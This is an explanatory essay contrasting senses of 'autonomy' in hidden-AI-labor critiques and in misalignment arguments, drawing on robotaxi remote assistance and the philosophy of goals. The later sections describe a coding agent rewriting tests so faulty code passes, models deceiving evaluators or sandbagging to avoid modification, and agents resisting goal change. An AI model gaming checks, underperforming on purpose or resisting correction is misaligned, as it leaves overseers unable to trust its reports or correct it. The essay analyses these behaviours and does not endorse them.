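# What "autonomy" means in critiques of hidden AI labor and in arguments about AI misalignment

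## Two arguments that share the word "autonomy"

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "autonomy" in several senses, and two groups reach conclusions that sound opposed. Scholars of hidden labor, the human work that an AI product depends on and its users do not see, say that AI systems are not autonomous. Researchers who study misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its makers or users intended, say that AI systems are becoming autonomous and that people may lose control of them.

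*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, by Rani and Williams of the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), describes "full" autonomy in self-driving cars as "still deeply dependent on human intervention". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), warns that the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can "autonomously plan, act, and pursue goals" in almost every task a person can do. If the two texts mean the same thing by autonomy, they cannot both be right about the same system. But both could be true of a single product if Rani and Williams mean that people still have to supply labor, while Bengio, Cohen and colleagues mean that the machine picks its own steps toward a goal.

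### Who makes each argument

The hidden-labor literature comes mainly from social scientists who study work, media and technology. Trade unions also contribute, including the Communications Workers of America, a US union that has written about the data workers who train, test and maintain AI tools. One of the field's main terms is "heteromation", from Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014). It means automation that works only because people do part of the task, often for little or no pay. Another is "ghost work", the title of a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. The Social Science Research Council explains it as short-term, on-demand tasks that workers around the world do through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2022) extends the inquiry to mines, fuel and data centers. Her claim about autonomy is conditional, since she writes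 that AI systems are not autonomous "without extensive, computationally intensive training".

Most of these critics want better treatment for the workers. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, say that any ethical framework for AI has to begin with that. Rani and Williams cite ILO surveys from 2022–23 in which Kenyan data workers earned US$1.10 an hour, while Indian workers earned US$2.20 at outsourcing firms and US$3.90 on microtask platforms. Yet about half of the workers in each country had a scientific or technical education. Rani and Williams call for independent audits of working conditions, evidence of living wages, legal limits on moderators' exposure to traumatic material and a ban on quotas that put speed above workers' health.

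Most writers on misalignment are computer scientists, and some of them work for the companies that build the systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Lawyers have taken it up too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, says that AI agents already "promote goals of their own".

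This group wants restraint in what companies build and how fast they build it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world, and that could screen the actions other systems propose. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field. The same week Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that other experts find such outcomes implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities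 or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior.

### How people make and run an AI system

Both arguments assume some knowledge of how developers build AI systems. The core of such a system is a model, a large network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, rather than by writing rules for its behavior. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

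The next stage, post-training, takes less computing but a great deal of human labor. Workers write ideal responses to complex prompts, and developers train the model on those responses. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rank them, and training rewards outputs that match people's preferences and penalizes those that don't. Rani and Williams point out that annotators' values and cultural habits enter the model this way. Some post-training needs less human judgment. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a computer can verify as correct, and they increasingly replace some human-made examples with synthetic data generated by software.

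Writing and ranking answers are both data work, which also includes labeling, cleaning and checking the data AI systems learn from. Other data workers mark pedestrians and road signs in images for self-driving cars, transcribe audio, or remove violent material from text that developers have collected from the internet. Rani and Williams distinguish data work from algorithmic work, the programming, tuning and debugging that data scientists do. In their view, only algorithmic workers get prestige and high pay.

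Run time is the period when a finished system is operating, as opposed to when people design and train it. (Engineers call the use of a trained model inference.) When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the model writes the itinerary from what it learned in training, and the annotators who ranked its practice answers take no part. Other people may still work during run time. Rani and Williams mention staff who remotely assist automated vehicles, moderators who judge posts that software cannot classify, and physicians who check an AI system's reading of a medical image. Training also often continues after release, as developers study how people use a product and fine-tune the model behind it.

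An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal, often one that a user has typed in ordinary language. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model drafts a plan, then repeatedly uses a tool and revises the plan based on the result. A chatbot asked to plan a trip returns an itinerary, whereas an agent with the right access could compare fares and buy the tickets. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give the example of Manus, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

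Misalignment is always relative to a particular party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, so a system could be aligned to its developer and misaligned to its user. Misalignment can arise without malice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. In such accounts, "goal" means what a system's behavior is directed at. The safety report defines the capabilities that bear on loss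 of control by observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness.

### From self-rule to unattended machines

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autonomia*, which combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines the Greek term as giving oneself the law. Immanuel Kant made self-legislation the core of his moral philosophy. In his view, a moral agent sets the principles of its own actions, and those principles must hold universally instead of expressing the agent's desires. Someone who merely follows a craving is therefore not autonomous in Kant's sense, even if nobody else interferes.

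Engineers use the word in a more modest sense. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) compares Kant's definition with the one used for mobile robots, the ability to respond to the environment without continuous external control. Adewumi and colleagues report a similar definition from NASA: the ability to function independently to achieve goals. Neither engineering definition requires the machine to choose its goals. Yamada calls autonomy "weak" when others set the goals, and reserves "strong autonomy" for an entity that sets its own goals and values.

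Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) criticize this borrowing in *Reframing AI Discourse*. They regard "autonomy" in AI research as a metaphor for several different kinds of computation, and they think it misleads the public, who take it to mean that a system is out of human control. They also criticize what they call "sociotechnical blindness", in which talk about AI tends to leave out the people who design, monitor and maintain a system. Their paper thus anticipates part of the hidden-labor critique, but it attributes much of the fear of runaway machines to loose language.

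### Three senses, and a delivery robot

Three senses of "autonomy" matter for the two arguments. Operational independence is the degree to which a system does a stated task, over a stated period, without human input while it runs. Self-direction is the degree to which a system chooses its own subgoals and means, keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, or sets its own goals. A level of autonomy is a rank on an engineering scale of how a system and its user or operator divide a task.

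A delivery robot carries parcels along the sidewalk from a depot to customers' doors. It has operational independence, for delivery and for the length of a shift, if nobody steers it or answers its requests between its departure and its return. It shows self-direction when it plans its own route or works out a detour around a closed street. Its maker may also assign it a level of autonomy, perhaps on a scale like the six-level one for cars, where the highest level requires no supervision by a driver. A robot that never needs an operator would rank at or near the top, and one that an operator has to watch at busy crossings would rank lower.

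These properties can vary separately. A machine that follows a painted line around a warehouse all night may need no help, yet it chooses almost nothing. Another might plan an ingenious route across a city and still need a remote operator's approval at every crossing. A machine's rank also depends on the scale. Adewumi and colleagues prefer a three-level scale whose highest level is the ability to develop one's own objectives. The delivery robot would not reach that level even after years of unattended service, because people choose the parcels and the addresses. The workers who labeled pictures of curbs and pedestrians to train the robot's software finished before it set out, so their work does not reduce its operational independence on a given shift, though it may matter in other ways.

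Authors on both sides use the word more loosely than this. Rani and Williams criticize the idea of machines that think, learn and act without human intervention, a picture that does not separate independence from self-direction. Uuk and colleagues describe a system as acting "autonomously" when it does not wait for explicit commands, which is close to operational independence. In the same passage, they describe systems that would follow no human intention and pursue goals "fully autonomously", by which they mean self-direction.

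Moral autonomy in Kant's sense is a fourth meaning of the word, and neither argument depends on it. The hidden-labor claim is about who does the work, so it doesn't matter whether robots have consciences. The misalignment argument requires only a system whose behavior keeps heading toward some outcome despite obstacles, including human objections. In Kant's terms, an agent that seized money and computing power to pursue a goal nobody intended would be closer to a creature driven by appetite than to one that acts on moral laws it gives itself. Similarly, a delivery robot that abandoned its parcel round to pursue its own goal would be more self-directed, but that alone would not make it a moral agent.

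## Independence from ongoing human input

An exact claim of operational independence has to name the system, the task, the period, the conditions, the kind of input the system does without, and the people who would otherwise supply it. For example, a delivery robot might need no steering from its operator during a four-hour shift on dry sidewalks, but still need the operator's advice each time it meets a closed street. Both claims can be true because steering and advice are different kinds of input.

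People can give a running system at least four kinds of input. They give it information when they tell it a fact, such as whether a gate is open, and an instruction when they tell it what to do next. They give approval when they permit a step it has proposed, and correction when they change or stop something it is already doing. In the extreme case of correction, a person takes over the controls. Who gives the input also matters. A customer who types in an address, an operator in a control room and a police officer who waves a robot off the road all give the robot instructions, but a critic would normally count only the operator's instructions as evidence against the maker's claim that the robot works unattended.

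Independence also comes in degrees. A delivery robot's maker could report the share of deliveries the robot finishes without a given kind of help, and that share might fall in snow, at night, or in a city its designers had never seen.

### Why "no human intervention" is too weak a test

Johnson and Verdicchio, who criticize the loose use of "autonomy" in AI research, build their own definition from simple examples. One is a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Nobody intervenes while it runs, so if autonomy meant only the absence of human intervention, this program and a great deal of other ordinary software would be autonomous. They conclude that this test is too weak, because the programmer determined every step of the printing when writing the code.

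Next they imagine a program that connects to a server and buys shares in the best company available. The designers have written the criteria for "best" into the code, but two companies can tie. One version of the program messages its user and buys whichever company the user picks. Another version breaks the tie with a rule that the designers chose in advance, which selects the first company in alphabetical order, the oldest, the newest, or one at random. Unlike the prime printer, both versions make a purchase that depends on data arriving from the server during the run, and they differ only in whether the run ever has to wait for a person.

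Johnson and Verdicchio use this comparison to define an artifact as autonomous when its course of action takes shape at run time, without human intervention, and in response to conditions in its environment. By this definition, the version that messages its user is less autonomous than the one that breaks ties itself.

The tie-breaking version need not be any more capable, and it may even trade worse, since alphabetical order is a poor reason to buy shares. It runs without the user because a designer made the user's decision in advance. Much of the independence that people admire in machines comes from humans making decisions in the months before a run instead of during it. Critics of hidden labor object that this earlier work is then overlooked.

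Johnson and Verdicchio compare three devices for watering gardens. The first waters at fixed intervals, so its owners have to switch it off after heavy rain and start it by hand during hot, dry spells. The second has a humidity sensor, which makes both interventions unnecessary. The third also has wheels and arms, so it could move around all the gardens in the area, check the soil in each, and carry water or turn on nearby spigots. They consider this robot the most autonomous of the three. On their account, autonomy grows as people have to intervene less and as the artifact's scope of action widens.

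Johnson and Verdicchio's definition combines independence from people with responsiveness to the environment and reach. Operational independence covers only the first. The prime printer is fully independent in this sense, but that means little because nothing in its situation ever varies, so it never needs help. Stating the conditions under which a system is independent captures most of what Johnson and Verdicchio wanted from environmental response. For example, a sprinkler on a timer would be independent in a place where the weather never changed. With a humidity sensor, it would be independent in an ordinary English summer, which is a much stronger claim.

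They also argue that independence makes a machine harder to predict, because people stop watching it and no longer know what input it has received. The owners of the missing watering robot, for example, can guess that it is in a neighbor's garden, but not which one. They also distinguish the "computational artefact", meaning the machine and its software, from the "AI system", which for them includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain the machine. In that sense, no AI system could be independent of people, because people are part of it. Companies and their critics do not always mean the same thing by "system", which could be a robotaxi or the whole robotaxi service.

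### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best case for measuring independence from ongoing human input. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who view the scene through the car's sensors and reply.

On February 3, 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run automated vehicles, asking how they use remote assistance staff. Two weeks later, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides each week.

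There are about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, which is one hour for about every 340 miles of driving and 34 rides. That comes to about 106 seconds of on-duty staff time per ride.

These ratios do rule out a conventional taxi service whose drivers sit in an office. Waymo has far too few agents for that, even allowing for the cars that are parked or charging. If the cars average 15 miles an hour (an assumption), driving four million miles a week takes about 267,000 vehicle-hours. That puts roughly 1,600 cars on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for every agent.

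The ratios alone do not show how often agents help, because Waymo has not published the share of their time that agents spend on requests or the average length of a request. If agents spend half their time on requests and each request takes 30 seconds, each agent handles 60 requests an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles of driving. If they spend a tenth of their time on requests and each takes five minutes, each agent handles 1.2 an hour, or one every 283 miles. Both rates are consistent with the same 70 people, though they differ by a factor of fifty. Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, which suggests that requests are short but does not show how many there are. The agents also have other duties, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and a specialized team deals with collisions, the police and towing.

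In its letter to Markey, Waymo explained that the software sends some requests when it could confidently proceed anyway, and that it resolves the "vast majority" by itself before an agent answers. Even a published count of requests would therefore not show how many were answered or how many answers changed what the car did, and the last number could be far smaller than the first. Markey had asked how often sessions occur per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that alters the driving plan.

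The leading finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to tell him how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility added that they could mislead without a standard way of counting. Motional came closest to an answer. It reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. But that share could shrink while the total number of interactions grew.

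Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its system performs. That may be right for safety, since a car that stops and waits for advice may be in no danger. For operational independence, the missing rates are the main evidence, and they would need to specify a period. Waymo's figures imply about 133 rides per vehicle per week. If, hypothetically, one ride in a hundred needed an answer from a person, at random, 99% of rides would be independent of such answers. Yet a given car would have only about a 26% chance of getting through a week without one, and the fleet would need 4,000 answers a week. With any small rate, a car's chance of needing no answers falls as the period gets longer.

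### Advice, approval and remote control

In their replies, the companies also describe the input itself, which varies more than the common term "remote assistance" suggests. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. They can offer information or suggestions about, for example, an unusual road closure, but by design they cannot drive the truck. At Motional, the car stops and sends staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or replace it with another path, such as two successive lane changes around a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behavior. Zoox's "tacticians" assess a scene or suggest a path. All four companies insist that the onboard software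 decides whether and how to act on the input it receives.

According to Tesla's letter, its operators have more control. They may advise the car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems and move it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, they may drive it. They can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 miles an hour. Tesla describes this as a rare measure for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive in person. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

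The kind of input determines how much delay a system can tolerate. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no study or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote advice. Waymo's median one-way lag is about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for its centers in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office treats the longer lag as a safety risk. Waymo replies that a slightly late answer does no harm, because its software avoids collisions by itself and checks every suggestion against what the sensors currently detect. That argument is strong when the question is about a parked truck, but weaker when the answer concerns something that can change within seconds.

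One such case occurred in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, which Texas law forbids. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

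Waymo had already recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted 19 or more occasions that school year on which its robotaxis broke the law by driving past a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Markey's office cites the January case to dispute the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice, and the case is good evidence against that assurance. The agent only gave a one-word answer to a factual question, and the car then made an illegal maneuver, so input called "advice" is not necessarily minor. Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driver's license, which Waymo does not require of its agents in the Philippines. According to the NTSB, this agent was in Michigan, so the error did not come from overseas staff. The case does not show that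 the car could not have managed alone, because it had stopped correctly before anyone replied and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A single incident also can't establish frequency, and the companies withheld that figure.

Markey's office and Waymo agree on most of the facts about remote assistance but disagree about how to interpret them. Waymo calls its driver "fully autonomous" because no person steers, brakes or accelerates. Markey's office writes that if agents help frequently, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", even if nobody drives them remotely. Waymo counts only control of the vehicle as human input, while Markey's office counts any guidance. The office does not know how often agents help, so its report does not show that the cars depend heavily on people.

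The companies and Markey's office also have different tasks in mind. Several companies say their vehicles remain safe without remote staff because a car or truck that loses its connection will find a place to pull over. Aurora makes it a safety requirement that an unanswered request should not endanger the truck. Markey's office sees the same fallback as a sign of dependence, since the vehicle stops working until it can reach a person again. The fallback supports the companies' claim if the task is to avoid a crash, but not if the task is to take a passenger to the airport, since a car waiting safely at the curb hasn't done that.

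The verdict on a company therefore depends on the entry in the blank for input. For Waymo and Tesla, on the companies' own descriptions and the NTSB's account, it comes out like this:

| Input that counts | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| A person driving the car remotely | Independent, with a 2 mph tool unused outside training | Dependent in rare cases, at up to 10 mph |
| Instructions, such as a suggested path | Dependent on some trips | Dependent on some trips |
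| Information or advice | Dependent on some trips, as with the school bus | Dependent on some trips |
| Staff on call in case of need | Dependent | Dependent |

People also give self-driving cars instructions outside routine driving. A student reported minor injuries after a Waymo car hit them in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, a human agent called 911 and later told the car to move to the curb. The agent chose where the car should go, but nobody steered it.

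### How lawmakers have drawn the line since March 2026

California's legislature had to choose between these readings when it wrote new rules for driverless vehicles. The early version of its bill covered anyone who monitors, advises or gives input to a commercial automated vehicle, as well as anyone who controls one. The text described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) would have required all of these workers to be in the United States and hold a valid California driver's license. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's in February would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, though the rule would have applied only to cars in California. Companies would also have had to send regulators monthly figures on incidents in which a remote worker exercised control.

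Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law on September 30, 2026. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), its location and licensing rules now apply to remote drivers, with no mention of people who only give advice. On that wording, this law would allow Waymo to keep its advisers in the Philippines, though separate state regulations approved in April set qualifications and training standards for both remote assistants and remote drivers. The digest mentions no minimum ratio of staff to vehicles. The law does require manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote assistance or remote driving sessions, so companies will need to estimate that peak. They must also report quarterly data on crashes, immobilized vehicles, obstructions and response times, but the digest lists no count of remote assistance sessions.

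Lawyers at Holland & Knight think the amendments addressed at least some of the industry's concerns (*California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, The Legal 500, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

California law already requires companies running driverless cars to keep people on call, however well the software drives. Since July 2026, each company must keep an emergency telephone line that a person answers within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave an area, and the company must direct its vehicles out within two minutes.

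Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed similar national rules. The Legal 500 dates his AV Emergency Response Coordination Act to August 2026 and considers action in this Congress unlikely. SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) connects the bill to incidents such as the July 4 gridlock, when dozens of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco traffic. Mullin's earlier AV Safety Data Act would make companies publish data on cars that stop unexpectedly or block emergency crews. The data would show how often the software and remote staff together failed to keep a car moving, but would omit every trip on which the staff's help worked.

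## Self-directed pursuit of goals

An AI agent asked to book a trip to Lisbon for under €300 could direct itself in at least five ways. It chooses means when it picks a flight over a train. It forms subgoals when it realizes it needs the user's passport number and looks for it. It persists past obstacles when it tries another airline after the first one's website rejects the payment. It would resist a change of goal if it kept booking after the user called off the trip, or if it copied its instructions to a place the user couldn't edit. And it would set or revise a final goal if it dropped the trip for a project nobody had requested, such as reorganizing the user's savings.

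When an agent books a trip, the trip is its final goal, the outcome its behavior is ultimately directed at, and getting the passport number is a subgoal. Customers buy agents for their ability to choose means, set subgoals and persist, but hardly anyone wants an agent that resists correction.

A system can have any of these abilities without the others. A robot vacuum may bump along a wall without a plan until it finds the gap, while an agent might make an excellent plan and abandon it at the first error message. Resisting changes to one's goals and revising them are in tension, since a system that blocked every change to its final goal would never revise it.

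### What it takes to have a goal

All of this assumes that a machine can have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if treating it as a rational pursuer of that goal reliably predicts its behavior. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but few opponents know either. Instead, they assume that the computer is trying to win and will choose a good move, and the assumption usually works. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance.

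Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two rival views of belief, and the same contrast applies to goals. On one view, whether someone has a belief is an internal fact that observers make educated guesses about, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it depends on an interpreter's judgment, like whether they have style or talent. Dennett takes something from each, holding that interpretation reveals patterns that are real. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that these patterns impose themselves on human affairs "with great vigor" and absorb physical disturbances. For example, a traveler determined to reach Lisbon will take a bus if a strike stops the trains, and someone who tracked only the movements of bodies and vehicles could not easily predict this.

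Critics worry that the intentional stance makes it too easy to attribute goals, because it also fits a thermostat. One can say that the thermostat closes a switch because it wants the room at 65 degrees and believes the room is colder. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that the animal wants food groups these cases together, which physiology would not do. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does about temperature.

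In *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Stephen Stich accepts much of Dennett's account but rejects its "infatuation with idealized rationality". His objection matters for language models, which often behave erratically and would therefore have no goals if only near-perfect reasoners could have them.

The main alternative to Dennett's view requires something inside the system to represent the outcome and steer behavior toward it. A conventional chess program qualifies, because its programmers wrote a function that scores positions. A thermostat also qualifies, because its dial setting represents a temperature. This requirement is therefore not simply stricter than Dennett's. Language models are harder to judge because nobody writes a goal into their weights, so researchers have to look for one.

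The two views differ on the agent that learned to collect a coin from one fixed spot. Until the researchers moved the coin, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" predicted its behavior equally well. On a strict predictive view, the agent did not have one goal rather than the other before then. On the representational view, its network may already have contained one rather than the other. The views differ less if a goal must also predict behavior in untested situations. Evidence from inside the network then helps to decide between goals that look the same in testing.

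*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to want both kinds of evidence. As systems become more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence of which goal produced it, because a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully when that serves those objectives. The paper points to experiments in which models deceived evaluators or underperformed on purpose, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If that reading is right, those models resisted a change of goal, but their behavior alone does not establish the motive.

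### Four systems compared

A thermostat, a chess program, a driverless car and a coding agent differ in which of the five abilities they have. Suppose a programmer tells the coding agent to make a program pass its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives correct results. The agent cannot fix the bug, so it rewrites the tests until the faulty program passes.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Driverless car with a destination | Coding agent that edits its tests |
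|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses means | No | Yes, its moves | Yes, its route and maneuvers | Yes, including one its user did not expect |
| Forms subgoals | No | In effect, such as trapping a queen | Yes, such as reaching the left lane before a turn | Yes, such as finding the test files |
| Persists past obstacles | Only by repeating one response | Yes, against the opponent's replies | Yes, by taking detours | Yes |
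| Resists a change of goal | No | No | No | No sign of it here |
| Sets or revises final goals | No | No | No | Depends on how one describes its goal |

A thermostat will keep the furnace running all day if a window is open in January. This is a kind of persistence, but the thermostat has only one way to respond to the cold. A chess program has far more options, but they are all moves on the board. No sequence of moves can stop its owner from switching it off or reprogramming it to lose, so even a superb player cannot defend its goal. A program's skill is therefore a poor guide to whether it could resist correction, which also depends on what its actions can affect.

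A driverless car can act in the physical world, but it accepts a new destination from its passenger. It may reject some instructions, as Waymo's software can reject a remote agent's suggestion. It does so to meet a goal that Waymo gave it, safe driving, which takes priority over reaching the passenger's destination.

The coding agent is the hardest case. Its user wanted a working program, so one could say the agent replaced that goal with another. One could also say it kept the instructed goal of passing the tests and found a means the user hadn't thought to forbid. An experimenter could learn more by locking the test files. If the agent then repaired the program, its behavior would fit the goal "make the tests pass". If it altered the testing software to report success, "get a report of success" would fit better.

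Under either description, the agent need not have invented its own goal. The goal could have come from the literal wording of the request or from training that rewarded passing tests. A system can therefore be misaligned with its user even if it chooses only means and subgoals.

### Whether a system could change its final goal

By Yamada's definitions, the chess program, the car and the coding agent are weakly autonomous because they choose the means to goals that people supply. The thermostat chooses nothing, so it is at most what he calls reactive, the level below. He argues that standard reinforcement learning produces only weak autonomy because designers define the reward and the agent learns only how to obtain it. To be strongly autonomous, a system would also need a function that lets it rebuild its own standards of evaluation.

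Yamada takes the distinction from Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), which calls the strong kind "full autonomy". Totschnig asks whether an artificial agent could ever have it, leaving aside whether anyone can build one now. He argues against a position he finds in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on long-term risk, and calls their reasoning the finality argument.

The argument assumes a rational agent that judges every action by its final goal. Changing that goal would also be an action, so the agent would judge the change by its current goal. It would reject the change, because with a new goal it would stop working toward the current one. No higher goal could justify the change, because a final goal serves no other goal.

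Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose makers tell it to produce paper clips. It improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, keeps its goal throughout, and converts the universe into paper clips. The same argument gives its supporters hope, since a machine that began with a benevolent goal would keep that goal too. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes the usual conclusion that people must learn to specify friendliness in a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by value. The argument also implies that such an agent would resist others' attempts to change its goal. Writers on misalignment count this among the subgoals that are useful for nearly any final goal, a claim they call instrumental convergence.

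Wheeler writes in *Autonomy* that unease about autonomous AI is most vividly expressed in the idea of a superintelligence with "self-generated goals" that diverge from ours. But Bostrom's paper-clip machine does not generate its own final goal. It is dangerous because it lacks strong autonomy and skillfully pursues a goal that someone else chose badly.

Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument that he does not think decisive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest commitments, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are a mix of instincts and social influences with no final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a definite one. The second is that pursuing paper clips to the end of the universe seems unintelligent. Defenders reply that this judgment projects human sensibilities onto a mind that may share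 none of them.

His own objection is that an agent's goals depend in two ways on what it understands about the world. First, the meaning of a goal can change as the agent learns more. Once the machine had used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, it might decide that another bent wire would not be a paper clip, and stop. More precise wording only postpones the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who received an order today phrased in terms of "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning released, would have to decide what the order now meant. A machine that learned much more than its makers might reinterpret its instructions just as drastically.

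The other way concerns validity. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, and would know that a goal is binding only if some value supports it. It would then adopt the goals that seemed valid to it. He concludes that people need not fear a paper-clip machine, but also cannot hope to keep a human-level AI under their control.

The point about meaning is the stronger of the two, and Bostrom partly concedes it when he writes that an AI might discover that its earlier ways of thinking about values rested on confusion. But such a discovery falls short of strong autonomy, because someone who works out what an old order means is interpreting it rather than choosing a new purpose. Totschnig says that the result is the same "for all practical purposes." That is fair if the question is whether the makers can predict the machine,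 but not if it is whether the machine sets its own goals.

Totschnig does not establish that a system will stop pursuing a goal it sees no justification for, but the point about validity depends on this premise. A machine could correctly explain why paper clips lack ultimate value and still go on making them. Bostrom would reject the premise because, under his "orthogonality thesis," almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Totschnig calls the argument incontrovertible, but it assumes much of what his opponents deny.

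Segerdahl (2022) reads the objection to paper-clip scenarios as a claim that they project an image of today's machines onto future AI, when they should project an image of general human intelligence. He doubts whether finding the right human self-image to project is a meaningful aim.

The finality argument's own weak point is its assumption of a definite final goal. A conventional program can have one written into its code. Totschnig explained in 2020 that existing systems keep their goals partly because they understand only one domain, as a self-driving car understands only traffic. That explanation fits language models less well because they handle many domains, although their weights usually stay fixed while they run. Whether they have a stable goal to protect is partly an empirical question.

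### Self-direction without independence, and the reverse

Operational independence and self-direction can vary separately. A thermostat is highly independent, since it can run for years without anyone touching it, but it has almost no self-direction. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers by joystick has little of either.

A coding agent can illustrate the other two cases. If its user lets it run commands freely overnight, it chooses its own approach, divides up the task and continues without human input until morning, so both its self-direction and its independence are high. If the user changes a setting so that a person has to approve every command, the agent still forms the same plans but has to wait whenever that person is away. The change lowers its independence but barely affects its self-direction.

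Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make a similar separation. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, which they define as acting without external direction or control, and separately on the complexity of the goals a system can form or pursue. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy and a 2 for goal complexity. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for goal complexity. A person has to start each of its tasks and check the output, but it can respond sensibly to a wider range of complicated requests. Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools, both get a 4 for goal complexity, but Waymo's car scores one level higher for autonomy.

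These ratings are the two authors' judgments, so they illustrate the separation but don't prove it. Their goal scale also mixes difficulty with origin, since the levels up to 4 rank how complicated a goal a system can handle, and only level 5 requires the system to generate its own goals. A system could therefore reach level 4 while pursuing only goals that people gave it.

### How steadily language models pursue goals

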